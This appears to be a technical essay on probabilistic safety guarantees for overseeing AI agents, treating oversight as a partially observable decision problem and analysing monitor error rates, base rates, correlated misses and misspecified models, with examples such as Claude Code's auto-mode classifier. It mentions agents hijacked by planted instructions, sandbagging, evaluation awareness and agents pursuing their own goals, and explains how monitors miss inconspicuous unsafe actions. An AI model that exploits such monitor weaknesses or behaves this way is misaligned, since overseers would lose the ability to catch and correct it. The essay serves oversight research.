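# Probabilistic safety guarantees for AI oversight under partial observation

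## Hidden states, observations and beliefs

A probabilistic safety guarantee for an AI system is an upper bound on the chance that the system does harm, for example "below 0.1% over the next month". The overseer is the person, organisation or program that uses this bound to decide whether the system may act. Overseers work from outputs and logs, and sometimes from the system's written reasoning or readings of its internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes while producing its output). They mostly can't observe the facts that determine whether the next action does damage, such as what the system is aiming at or whose files it is about to delete. The overseer therefore has to assign a probability to each possible state of these facts, and a guarantee based on those probabilities can be no more reliable than they are.

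One working example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a language model that runs commands and edits files on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", a second model, the transcript classifier, approves or blocks the riskier actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because a persuasive one could win approval for a bad action. It also removes the results of earlier commands because attackers can plant instructions in them. As a result, if the agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous operation but was wrong about whether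 the user had consented to it. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) may or may not want the agent to overwrite a branch's history.

A supervisor cannot avoid errors by blocking every action. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated back office, requires a supervising model to choose "proceed" or "intervene" before every irreversible action. Interrupting an agent that would have succeeded and letting one make a mistake both count against the supervisor.

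### The formal model

The standard description of such a situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the notation of Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, it has six parts:

- S, the set of states the world can be in, which the decision-maker cannot read directly;
- A, the set of actions open to the decision-maker;
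- T(s, a, s′), the probability that the world moves to state s′ when it is in state s and the decision-maker takes action a;
- Ω, the set of possible observations;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of receiving observation o after action a has led to state s′;
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" refers to the assumption, built into T, that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

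The term "agent" can mislead, because in this literature it means the party that decides without seeing the state. In AI oversight, that party is the overseer, who can approve, refuse or ask for another reading. The AI agent is part of the world the overseer observes.

The model predates the AI systems discussed here by half a century. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, traces the first work on controlling random processes with incomplete information to Shiryaev and Dynkin, and the first explicit model to Drake. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, treated the problem as one of control theory. Operations research, which applies mathematics to problems such as running factories, took it up next. Smallwood and Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite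 Horizon* (1973) uses the example of machine maintenance, where the controller sees outputs that are only probabilistically related to the machine's condition. Monahan's example is a frog on a lily pond in fog, unsure which pad it is sitting on. Kaelbling and her co-authors then brought the methods into artificial intelligence, using the example of a robot lost in an office building.

### Updating a belief

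A belief b assigns a probability b(s) to every hidden state s. Each time the overseer takes an action a and receives an observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability of reaching s′ under the old belief, added up over every state the world could have been in before. The factor O(s′, a, o) then weights this by the probability of observing o after action a leads to s′. Dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of that observation, makes the new belief add up to 1.

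Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate belief updating with a robot in a corridor of four cells, with a goal in the third. The robot can detect the goal when it stands on it, the other cells look identical, and one attempted move in ten goes the wrong way. At the start, the robot assigns a probability of one third to each of cells 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east and detects no goal, the probabilities become 10% for cell 1 and 45% each for cells 2 and 4. After a second move east, again with no goal detected, the probability of cell 4 rises to 73.6%. The robot's only observations were that it had not detected the goal, yet its belief changed a lot, while every cell except the goal kept some probability. An overseer who keeps receiving clean logs is in much the same position, because the only evidence is that nothing has been detected.

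Once the overseer has the belief, it can discard the record of past actions and observations. Under the Markov assumption, the past affects the future only through the present state, so old observations matter only for what they reveal about that state, which the belief already contains. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Monahan credits Striebel with the proof for a wide class of control problems, and recent work such as *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) uses the result to consider only policies that depend on the belief alone. The result holds if the model is right. A POMDP treats everything except the current state as known, but the overseer of a language model has to estimate or guess T and O.

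### One agent, one monitor

Take an AI agent that is about to start a run, and suppose that the probability of the run being unsafe is 1%. A monitor is a procedure that turns observations of the agent into a score, a flag or a decision. This one flags 90% of unsafe runs and 5% of safe ones. The hidden state has two values, "unsafe" and "safe", and for the moment it does not change between readings, so T drops out of the calculation. In 10,000 runs the expected counts are:

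| | Flag | Clean reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All runs | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Each column gives a belief about whether a run is unsafe. Of the 585 flagged runs, 90 are unsafe, so after a flag the belief in "unsafe" is 90/585, or 15.4%. After a clean reading it is 10/9,415, or 0.106%. Bayes' rule gives the same figures directly. For a flag, the calculation is 0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.154.

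The probability that a flagged run is unsafe is much lower than many people expect from a monitor that catches 90% of unsafe runs. Safe runs outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so the 5% of safe runs that are flagged outnumber the 90% of unsafe runs that are flagged. Psychologists call neglecting this imbalance the base-rate fallacy. To avoid it, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that predict misconduct before it happens, restates its results at a realistic base rate of 8%. Even after a flag, "safe" remains the more probable state. An overseer who kept only the most probable state would therefore treat flagged and clean runs alike, although a flagged run is about 145 times as likely to be unsafe as a clean one.

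The monitor is hypothetical, but real monitors perform similarly. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go rogue, reports a language-model judge that catches 95.4% of rogue cases and falsely flags 5.6% of the rest. Rogue cases make up 8.1% of its test set, so about 60% of the judge's alerts are true. If only 1% of cases were rogue, 14.7% of the same judge's alerts would be true. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of runs are under attack.

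Suppose the first reading is clean and the overseer takes a second. If the two readings are independent given the hidden state, an unsafe run has a 1% chance of passing both, and after two clean readings the overseer's belief that the run is unsafe falls to 0.011%. (One flag and one clean reading, in either order, would leave it at 1.9%.) If the second reading repeats the first, as when the same deterministic monitor runs again on the same transcript, it will be clean whatever the hidden state is, so the belief stays at 0.106%. An overseer who treated these readings as independent would get a figure more than nine times too low.

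When a monitor's readings fail together, it is a sign that the model's hidden state is too coarse. Observations must depend only on the state and the action, but readings with a shared error have another common cause, perhaps that the harmful command looks routine. Splitting the "unsafe" state into conspicuous and inconspicuous kinds fixes the model. It also shows that no number of clean readings from that monitor will rule out the inconspicuous kind.

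Real pairs of readings tend to fall between independence and repetition. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught 14.6% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 6 of the 116 it allowed (5.2%). Although the second rate rests on just six blocks, an overseer who added a human check after the classifier would probably overestimate the benefit by assuming that the human would catch 13.6% of the commands the classifier missed.

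If the hidden state can change between readings, the belief update needs T again. Suppose a safe run has a 0.1% chance of turning unsafe at each step, because the agent might read a web page with hostile instructions. The belief after the first clean reading then rises from 0.106% to 0.206% before the second reading arrives. A second, independent clean reading lowers it to 0.022%, about twice the figure for a state that does not change.

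### Error rates and total variation distance

The rows of the table give error rates, which do not depend on the prior. Suppose the overseer approves clean runs and refuses flagged ones. The false admission rate, α, is the probability of approving an action when the hidden state makes it unsafe, which here is 10/100, or 10%. The false refusal rate, β, is the probability of refusing an action when the hidden state makes it safe, which here is 495/9,900, or 5%. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same letters for gates, which are checks that every proposed action must pass before it is carried out, and calls 1 − β the gate's usefulness.

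α is the chance that an unsafe run is approved, here 10%. It is easy to confuse with the belief after a clean reading, which is the chance that a run with a clean reading is unsafe, here 0.106%. If unsafe runs were ten times as common, that belief would rise roughly tenfold, but α would not change.

Both rates depend on the monitor and its decision rule, and changing the rule can lower one rate while raising the other. The first stage of Claude Code's classifier, which is instructed to block when in doubt, has a β of 8.5% and an α of 6.6%. A second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags, and for the whole pipeline Anthropic reports a β of 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary actions and an α of 17% on 52 real dangerous ones. β also varies with the kind of safe run. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports that the detector with 12.2 false alerts per true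 one flagged 11.8% of benign runs, 38.7% of "hard negatives", and 21.8% of runs in which an attack had failed. Its false refusal rate in use would depend on how common each kind of run was.

Total variation distance, written δ, measures how differently two hidden states show up in the observations, independently of any decision rule. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In the example, the event "flag" has probability 0.90 under "unsafe" and 0.05 under "safe", while "clean" has 0.10 and 0.95. Both differences are 0.85, so δ = 0.85. With two independent readings, the event with the largest difference is "at least one flag", which has probability 0.99 for an unsafe run and 0.0975 for a safe one, so δ rises to 0.8925. If the second reading only copies the first, δ stays at 0.85.

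*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) constructs transcripts for which δ is known exactly. In each transcript, an assistant that serves several customers states a personal detail, which in the leak condition belongs to the wrong customer. If both customers' values come from the same pool and are assigned by coin toss, transcripts with leaks and transcripts with correct answers have the same distribution, so δ = 0. If the leaked value is always of the wrong type, such as a blood group instead of a delivery address, δ = 1. If a fraction λ of the leaks use the wrong type, δ = λ.

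### What is hidden in a language model

When a language model is at work, the hidden state includes much besides the model. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may go further in helping than the user would allow, misjudge what its action will affect, be controlled by text an attacker planted, or pursue a goal of its own. The single value "unsafe" in the example combines these cases, although a monitor may well catch one kind far more often than another. Some hidden facts lie outside the run that the overseer is watching. Xu points to sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, and to evaluation awareness, where a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested. Each is defined by a difference between two runs, so the hidden state has to include what the model would have done in other circumstances.

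The overseer can observe the model's answers and commands, its written reasoning, its activations, or a second run of the same task under changed conditions. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an observer model that shares its weights (the learned numbers that determine a network's behaviour) with the assistant it oversees. The observer outperformed existing oversight methods on five tasks, and its lead over external methods depended in part on the shared weights.

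Further observations cannot hurt an overseer that applies Bayes' rule exactly with a correct model, since it can always ignore them. Real monitors have no such guarantee. Anthropic's classifier did worse on the test set of overeager actions when it also received the agent's explanations and command results. Anthropic guesses that the extra text made the transcript harder to follow and gave the agent more chances to influence the classifier's judgement.

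## What the probability in a safety guarantee refers to

In the running example, suppose that every unsafe run the overseer approves causes harm and that no other run does. Ten of the 10,000 runs then cause harm. An overseer could give the probability of harm as 0.106% of the 9,415 clean runs, 0.1% of all runs or 10% of the 100 unsafe runs.

### Three readings of one limit

Let h be the history of observations and decisions so far, s the hidden state, b₀ the prior belief and ε the limit. "The probability of harm is at most ε" can then mean any of the following:

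| Reading | Exact statement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional on the history | Pr(harm given h) ≤ ε for every history h that can occur | 0.106% after a clean reading, 0 after a flag |
| Averaged over histories | Σₕ Pr(h) × Pr(harm given h) ≤ ε | 0.1% |
| Worst case over hidden states | Pr(harm given s) ≤ ε for every state s | 10% if unsafe, 0 if safe |

The averaged figure also equals Σₛ b₀(s) × Pr(harm given s), which here is 1% × 10%. An average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so a limit that holds for every hidden state also holds on average, under any prior. For the same reason, a limit that holds after every history also holds on average.

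However, a worst-case limit does not carry over to individual histories. Suppose that 90% of runs were unsafe and the same monitor missed 10% of the unsafe runs. The averaged risk would be 9%. But of 10,000 runs, 1,850 would come out clean and 900 of those would be unsafe, so the chance of harm after a clean reading would be 48.6%.

All of these figures measure only whether harm happens, so a deleted scratch file counts the same as a deleted customer database. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a framework for estimating the risk of deployed AI systems, instead defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm. A limit on expected harm also limits the probability of large losses, because the chance of a loss of at least c is at most the expected loss divided by c. An expected loss of $100 per run therefore caps the chance of losing $100,000 or more at 0.1%, but it constrains the chance of smaller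 losses much less.

### Who needs which figure

An operator deciding whether to approve the current run needs the conditional figure, because they have already seen the reading. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) defines this figure for a sequence of observations. It is the probability of a safety violation within a set number of steps, averaged over the paths the system may have taken, with each path weighted by its probability given the observations. Since the probabilities in the model are uncertain, the monitor allows a range for each and reports the highest risk that any model within those ranges gives. If the operator knew only that between 0.5% and 2% of runs were unsafe, such a monitor would report 0.21% after a clean reading. That figure is cautious only if the true model lies within the ranges.

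A company or regulator that answers for thousands of runs will mostly care about the average risk, which tells it how much harm to expect in total. But the average can hide a higher risk in some kinds of run. For example, an overall risk of 0.1% could mean 1% in the tenth of runs that browse the web and none in the rest. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, study machine-learning components such as a car's object detector. They divide the operating conditions into situations (rain or dry, day or night) and hold a separate guarantee for each. They also combine these, weighted by how often each situation occurs, into an overall guarantee.

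Someone who doesn't trust the prior needs a worst-case guarantee. So does an overseer facing an attacker, because the attacker may be able to make unsafe runs as common as they like.

People in aviation have argued over this choice for decades. Satellite navigation systems for aircraft broadcast a bound on the position error, which the error may exceed with a probability of only 10⁻⁷ per landing approach. According to Walter, Enge and DeCleene, in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*, that limit applies in principle to every approach and is not an average over all conditions. Pullen, Walter and Enge, in *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users*, call the aviation reading "specific risk". Analysts assume that every credible danger that someone could in principle have known about is present in its most harmful form. A danger counts as credible if its prior probability exceeds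 its share of the risk budget, so analysts still need a prior to decide which states the worst case includes. In the example, "unsafe" has a prior of 1%, well above a limit of 0.1%, so analysts would include it and the specific risk would be 10%. If one run in a million were unsafe, they would leave that state out.

This strictness makes the error bounds much larger. Pullen and his co-authors compared the bounds of WAAS, the American system, with its largest observed errors in each quarter from 2004 to 2010. The vertical bound was on average 5.4 times the error. They estimate that users who accept average risk, such as drivers and ships near shore, could cut horizontal bounds from 15–20 metres to 6–8 metres at the same stated probability.

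The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets the probability of failure in more than one way for aircraft systems. Its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives a method for calculating an average probability of failure per flight hour. But this average can be acceptably low even when some aircraft are flying with a hidden fault that leaves them one failure away from disaster. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) therefore adds limits for catastrophes caused by two failures, either of which could stay undetected for more than one flight. An AI overseer could similarly set separate limits on the average risk and on the risk once a monitor has failed undetected.

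### Confidence in the error rates

So far we have assumed the 90% detection rate. In practice an overseer has to measure it, for example by running the monitor on 50 runs known to be unsafe. If the monitor catches 45, the observed miss rate is 10%, but a worse monitor could also catch 45 by chance. A monitor with a true miss rate of 20% would miss five or fewer in 4.8% of such tests. The 95% upper confidence limit, just under 20% here, is the miss rate at which the chance of five or fewer misses is exactly 5%.

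At a miss rate of 20%, every figure for the example roughly doubles, to 0.21% after a clean reading, 0.2% on average and 20% in the worst case. An overseer who promised "below 0.15% on average" based on the observed 10% miss rate could not defend that promise at 95% confidence. If the 1% prior is taken as known, they can say with 95% confidence that the average risk is at most 0.2%. This claim contains two probabilities, and the 95% refers to the test. If many overseers ran such tests, at least 95% of them would get an upper limit no lower than the true miss rate.

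A Bayesian can fold the uncertainty about the monitor into a single number. Herd and colleagues do so by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts, which in the example gives an expected miss rate of 6/52, or 11.5%, and an average risk of 0.115%. That is the right number for a bet on the next run, if one accepts the starting assumption. It is a poor summary of how bad the monitor might be, for which the Bayesian calculation also gives an upper limit of about 20%. (Conformal calibration, which sets a monitor's threshold from past cases, typically averages over the calibration sample too.)

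### One moment or a whole period

A safety guarantee must also specify a time span. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees for a robot that can't observe its position directly. One is that at each moment the robot is outside the danger zone with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The other is that it stays outside for the whole mission with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The second, a horizon guarantee, is much harder to give because the chance of at least one failure accumulates over time.

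Suppose the example has 100 successive runs, each with a freshly drawn hidden state. The chance that all of them pass without harm is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90.5%, so a 0.1% risk per run becomes a 9.5% risk of at least one harmful run in the series. If all 100 readings are clean and the overseer approves every run, that risk is 10.1%.

Vahs and colleagues build their horizon guarantee in a similar way. Their controller represents the belief as a large set of sample positions and moves each one forward between measurements. It tracks each sample's smallest safety margin so far, because a path that enters the danger zone and leaves again still counts as a failure. It then picks a control input that keeps a large enough share of the samples safe for the whole interval. If each of M intervals is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, the mission is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴹ.

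The result requires that the samples be independent draws from the true belief, that the controller can always find a suitable input, and that no new measurement reveals that the belief was already too dangerous. The last condition never failed in the paper's experiments, but an overseer of AI systems can hardly assume it, since a flag is such a measurement. The multiplication also requires each interval's limit to hold given that all earlier intervals were safe. Without this, the overseer can still add the limits, and by Boole's bound the probability of any failure in the 100 runs is at most 10%.

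To keep a whole period within ε, each interval needs a limit of 1 − (1 − ε)^(1/M). For 0.1% over 100 runs that is about 0.001% per run, a hundredth of what the monitor in the example achieves. (The paper prints 1 − ε^(1/M), apparently a slip. It would allow 6.7% per run and leave only a 0.1% chance of getting through all 100 safely.)

The per-run figure does not determine the risk for the series. Suppose the hidden state belongs to the model, so that either all 100 runs are unsafe or none is, and the overseer continues the series even after a flag. Each run still has a 0.1% chance of harm. If the monitor's readings are independent, it will almost certainly miss at least one harmful run from an unsafe model, so the risk for the series is about 1%, the chance that the model is unsafe. If the monitor instead gives the same reading every time, the risk is 0.1%. The expected number of harmful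 runs is 0.1 in every case, but the cases differ in whether those runs are spread over many series or concentrated in a few.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) applies the same arithmetic in the opposite direction, to language-model agents that lose track of a safety constraint during a long task. Suppose the agent has at least a 0.1% chance of breaking the constraint at each opportunity, however safe the run has been so far. Then the chance of a violation within 1,000 opportunities is at least 63%, and with endless opportunities a violation is practically certain. The paper counts only moments when a violation is possible, so length alone does not make a conversation dangerous. A violation still counts if the agent later repairs the damage.

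### Constraints on future beliefs

An ordinary chance constraint limits the probability of harm averaged over everything the overseer may observe later. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, object that this average can hide a possible observation after which harm is likely. In their example, a robot considers an action that can lead to three equally likely observations. Its probability of being safe would be 10% after one of them and 100% after either of the others. The average is 70%, so the action meets a 70% safety requirement, even though it has a one-in-three chance of leaving the robot probably unsafe.

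Their alternative has two thresholds. The inner one sets which future beliefs are acceptable, for instance those that give at least 70% to "safe". The outer one sets the minimum probability that every belief along the way will be acceptable. The robot's action meets the inner threshold in only two cases out of three, so it fails any outer threshold above 67%.

Suppose the overseer in the running example has to approve a run before the monitor's reading arrives. The monitor has a 5.85% chance of flagging the run, which would raise the overseer's belief in "unsafe" to 15.4%. Otherwise, that belief will drop to 0.106%. The probability-weighted average of the two beliefs is the prior, 1%, so the run satisfies an ordinary limit of 1%. There is a 94.15% chance that the future belief will be 1% or less, so the run fails if the overseer requires that chance to be at least 95% but passes if they require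 only 90%.

An overseer can satisfy this form of constraint by switching the monitor off. The belief then stays at 1%, and the run passes even the strictest outer requirement, though it is no safer than before. The constraint is useful to an overseer who wants to avoid situations that call for an emergency stop, but it has to come with a rule about what they must observe.

Zhitnikov and Indelman's constraint is also stricter in only one respect. They consider it an advantage that their constraint, unlike the ordinary one, doesn't get harder to satisfy as the horizon grows. But this is because it checks each belief separately. A series of 100 runs, each with a 0.1% risk, would satisfy an inner limit of 0.1% at every step and still have a 9.5% chance of harm. A guarantee about the whole series requires a limit on execution risk, the probability of at least one violation from the current belief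 onward.

### Whose probability it is

Suppose the overseer is judging a single new model with fixed weights, which either will or won't misuse its access. A critic can object that "1% unsafe" then describes the overseer's ignorance, not a property of the model. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows why this objection matters in practice. It distinguishes aleatory probability, the share of endlessly repeated trials in which an event occurs, from epistemic probability, which expresses imperfect knowledge of something that may well be fixed.

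Their example is satellite collisions. Analysts estimate two satellites' orbits from noisy tracking data and compute the probability that the satellites will pass within R of each other, where R is their combined radius. Worse data spread this probability over a wider range of possible distances, so less of it falls within R. Even if the best estimate is a head-on collision, the computed collision probability can't exceed 1 − exp(−R²/2S²), where S is the standard deviation of the estimated displacement in each direction. When S is ten times R, which is common, the analysts will be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, whatever orbits they estimate.

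A low alarm threshold doesn't solve the problem. A NASA team treats computed probabilities above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and his co-authors calculate that this rule catches 91% of head-on collisions when S is 10 times R, 65% when it is 20 times R, and none beyond about 34 times R. If a faulty thruster were pushing a satellite about at random, more spread would make a collision less likely, but recomputing the orbit from worse data increases the spread without moving the satellite.

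The false confidence theorem generalises the point to almost any continuous quantity. Whatever the quantity's true value, there is some false statement about it to which the method will very probably assign a very high probability. The proof uses an interval around the true value that is so narrow it receives almost no probability. The statement that the value lies outside this interval is false but receives nearly all the probability. Most such statements are unimportant, and Balch and colleagues accept that one has to check case by case whether an important statement, such as "these satellites will miss each other", is affected.

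The theorem does not cover the running example, whose state has only two values, and worse data do not lower the computed risk there. As the monitor deteriorates, the belief in "unsafe" after a clean reading rises from 0.106% towards the prior of 1%. Worse data do lower the computed risk in the satellite calculation because, as *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) points out, that calculation amounts to starting from a flat prior, which gives any small region such as "collision" almost no probability.

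A milder version of the problem remains. When the run is unsafe, the overseer's belief in "safe" is 84.6% after a flag and 99.9% after a clean reading. With a worthless monitor, it is always 99%. An overseer who uses the worthless monitor and approves any run with a belief in "unsafe" below 2% would approve every unsafe run, while correctly reporting an average risk of 1%.

The Bayesian reply is strongest when the prior is a frequency. If one in a hundred runs of this kind is actually unsafe, then 0.106% is a frequency too, and Balch and colleagues concede in a footnote that one could call such a probability aleatory. For a single new model, there may be no such population of runs. The Bayesian can still answer that the overseer has to decide about this model, and that the false admission rate is not enough to decide on because it does not depend on how common unsafe runs are. That seems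 right to the extent that the overseer has some basis for the 1%, since a guarantee calculated from a guessed prior is also a guess.

The frequentist alternative is to control how often the procedure errs, whatever the hidden state. Balch and his co-authors adopt a criterion from Martin and Liu, which requires that a method give a false statement a belief of 1 − x or more with probability at most x. These beliefs need not add up to 1. In the example, the overseer could assign 90% to "safe" after a clean reading and 95% to "unsafe" after a flag, with zero for the other statement each time. An unsafe run would then produce the false 90% in only 10% of cases, and a safe run would produce the false 95% in 5%. If the monitor never flagged anything, both beliefs would be zero, which would reflect the lack of evidence better than 99% "safe". However, the 95% belief after a flag is not the probability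 that the run is unsafe, which is still 15.4% with the 1% prior.

The frequentist guarantee also makes the overseer refuse more safe runs. At a miss rate of 10%, the overseer needs three independent clean readings per run to bring the false admission rate down to 0.1%, and it refuses 14.3% of safe runs. If the miss rate is 20%, the upper limit from the 50 test runs, it needs five readings and refuses 22.6%. A Bayesian who trusts the estimate that 1% of runs are unsafe, and wants at most a 0.1% risk after clean readings, needs only two readings at the 10% miss rate and refuses 9.8%. At that miss rate, two readings are enough as long as no more than about 8% of runs are unsafe. Three readings keep the average risk within 0.1% whatever the share of unsafe runs.

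## Where the overseer's belief comes from and what happens when it is wrong

The running example has so far used a monitor that catches 90% of unsafe runs. Suppose it really catches 30%. Of 10,000 runs, 70 of the 100 unsafe ones then get a clean reading, as do the same 9,405 safe ones, so the risk after a clean reading is 70/9,475, or 0.74%. The overseer will still report 0.106%, a seventh of the true figure. A clean reading gives the overseer almost no evidence of the error, because its probability is 94.15% at the assumed detection rate and 94.75% at the real one.

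Over many runs, the share flagged falls from 5.85% to 5.25%. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) studies tests that check after every observation whether the record still fits the assumed model, while limiting the probability of ever raising a false alarm. With that limit at 5%, even a test designed to detect a fall in the catch rate to exactly 30% would need about 8,900 runs on average. The overseer also could not tell from the alarm what had gone wrong, because a monitor that catches 90% would flag the same 5.25% of runs if only 0.29% were unsafe. An overseer who trusts the monitor would therefore conclude that the agent had become safer and cut the reported risk to 0.03%.

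Bayes' rule can't correct a wrong model, because it revises the probabilities of the hidden states but takes the prior, T and O as given. Statisticians call a model misspecified when the true process is not among those it allows. To guard against misspecification, an overseer can learn the model from recorded runs, spread its belief over several competing theories, or do without a model and set the monitor's threshold directly from past cases.

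### Markov models learned from recorded runs

If designers can record runs together with the true state, for example in a simulator, they can estimate T and O by counting. Skurka and colleagues, whose monitor reports the highest risk within a range of models, define what such a monitor should aim for. Their "ideal monitor" estimates the true risk from the observations with the smallest mean squared error, which means it reports the expected risk given the observations. A "cautious" monitor never reports less risk than the ideal one.

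The learning procedure starts by giving every transition that the designers consider possible a probability range from almost 0 to almost 1. After each batch of simulated runs, it counts how often each state occurred and which state came next, and uses these frequencies to update both ends of each range. It then calculates the lowest and highest risk for a sample of observation sequences. Where these two values are far apart, it simulates more runs of that kind. It stops once the average gap between them is small enough.

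A theorem shows that the ranges converge on the true probabilities as the number of samples grows without limit, provided the learned model has the same states as the real system. It doesn't guarantee that the true probabilities lie inside the ranges when learning stops, which the monitor's caution depends on. The experiments are encouraging, though. In a benchmark where one robot tracks another, a monitor with a single estimate for each probability understated the ideal risk for almost half of the observation sequences, while the monitor with ranges almost always overstated it. In a benchmark with very rarely visited states, the single-estimate monitor rated some high-risk sequences as low-risk because it had hardly any data on them.

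Skurka and her co-authors also hid some of the state variables from the learner, so the convergence theorem does not apply. In this coarse version of a snakes-and-ladders game, even the monitor with ranges understated the risk of some sequences. The ranges account for uncertainty about how often one known state follows another, but not for a missing state.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies learned Markov models to language-model agents, but without a hidden state. It describes the agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts that a program can read directly, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one combination of facts follows another. In the paper's example, the stove came on in 31 of 184 recorded transitions from "stove off, agent in kitchen", so the model gives this step a probability of 16.85%. ProbGuard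 uses these probabilities to calculate the chance of staying safe from the current state. If that chance falls below a threshold, it stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's prompt.

In simulated household tasks, stopping the agent whenever its estimated chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut the share of unsafe outcomes from 40.63% to 2.60%, but it also cut task completion from 59.38% to 10.42%. The estimates look unreliable in the driving tests, where the method raised an alarm in every safe run at a 70% threshold. At a 30% threshold, it raised no alarms in the safe runs and still gave some warning before every violation.

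ProbGuard comes with a theorem that, with enough recorded runs, the estimated chance of staying safe will be within a chosen error of the true one, at a chosen confidence. For an error of ten percentage points at 95% confidence, this requires 185 to 1,016 runs in the driving scenarios and 530 to about 100,000 in the household ones. Wang and his co-authors used 30 per scenario, and they present the results as evidence that the monitor is useful, not as certification. Even the full number of runs would be of little help with a 0.1% risk limit, since an estimated risk of zero would be compatible with a true risk of 10%.

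ProbGuard also acknowledges that its theorem does not cover a poor choice of which facts the model records. In its kitchen example, the agent must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on, but the model records only whether the time limit has passed. It therefore gives the same risk after one minute away as after nine, and more data would only make the average over those minutes more precise. For traffic rules with deadlines, ProbGuard solves this problem by adding a countdown to the state. With a language-model agent, the missing fact may be what the agent is trying to achieve, which no program can observe directly.

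### A posterior over theories of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) spread the overseer's belief over many theories of how the world works, each with its own probability that a given action causes harm. They assume that one theory is right but that the overseer doesn't know which. Following the majority could mean overruling the correct theory. Using the most pessimistic estimate can't understate the risk, but it could let a single far-fetched theory block every action. They therefore use the most pessimistic theory among those that the data leave plausible.

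Suppose the overseer in the running example assigns a probability of 95% to the theory that the monitor catches 90% of unsafe runs, and 5% to the theory that it catches 30%. One clean reading raises the probability of the second theory to only 5.03%. The average risk over both theories is then 0.138%, while the risk under the second, more pessimistic theory is 0.74%. With a limit of 0.2%, an overseer who uses the average would approve the run, and one who uses the cautious rule would refuse it.

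The overseer ranks theories by posterior probability to decide which are plausible. A theory stays in the plausible set if its posterior is at least a fraction c of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. Let η be the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. If c is smaller than η times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − η the true theory never leaves the set. The highest harm probability given by any theory in the set is then never below the true harm probability.

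The proof uses W, which is 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. When an observation z arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies W by P(z)/P\*(z), where P\*(z) is the probability of z under the true theory and P(z) is its average probability over all theories, weighted by their current posteriors. Since z occurs with probability P\*(z), the expected value of this factor is the sum of P(z) over the possible observations. That sum is at most 1, so W does not rise on average. A positive quantity that doesn't rise on average has a probability of at most η of ever reaching 1/η times its starting value. If W were a share price and this probability were higher, an investor could expect a profit from buying the share and selling it when it reached that level. The posterior of the true theory therefore stays above η times its prior with probability at least 1 − η, which is enough to keep that theory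 in the set.

The theorem assumes that the overseer gives the true theory a prior probability above zero. If the overseer never considered that the monitor might catch only 30%, that theory has a prior of zero, and no data can raise its probability. If the prior excludes the true theory and the observations are independent draws from one source, the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to those of the true theory, but those theories are not guaranteed to be pessimistic enough about harm.

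The overseer also has to choose c without knowing the prior of the true theory, and a small c can keep wrong theories in the set for a long time. In the example, protection against the 30% theory at η = 5% requires a c below 0.25%. If the monitor actually catches 90% of unsafe runs, the 30% theory would take about 8,700 readings on average to drop out of the set, and the overseer would refuse every run until then. A few test runs known to be unsafe would distinguish the two theories much faster, because the monitor is three times as likely to flag such a run under the 90% theory.

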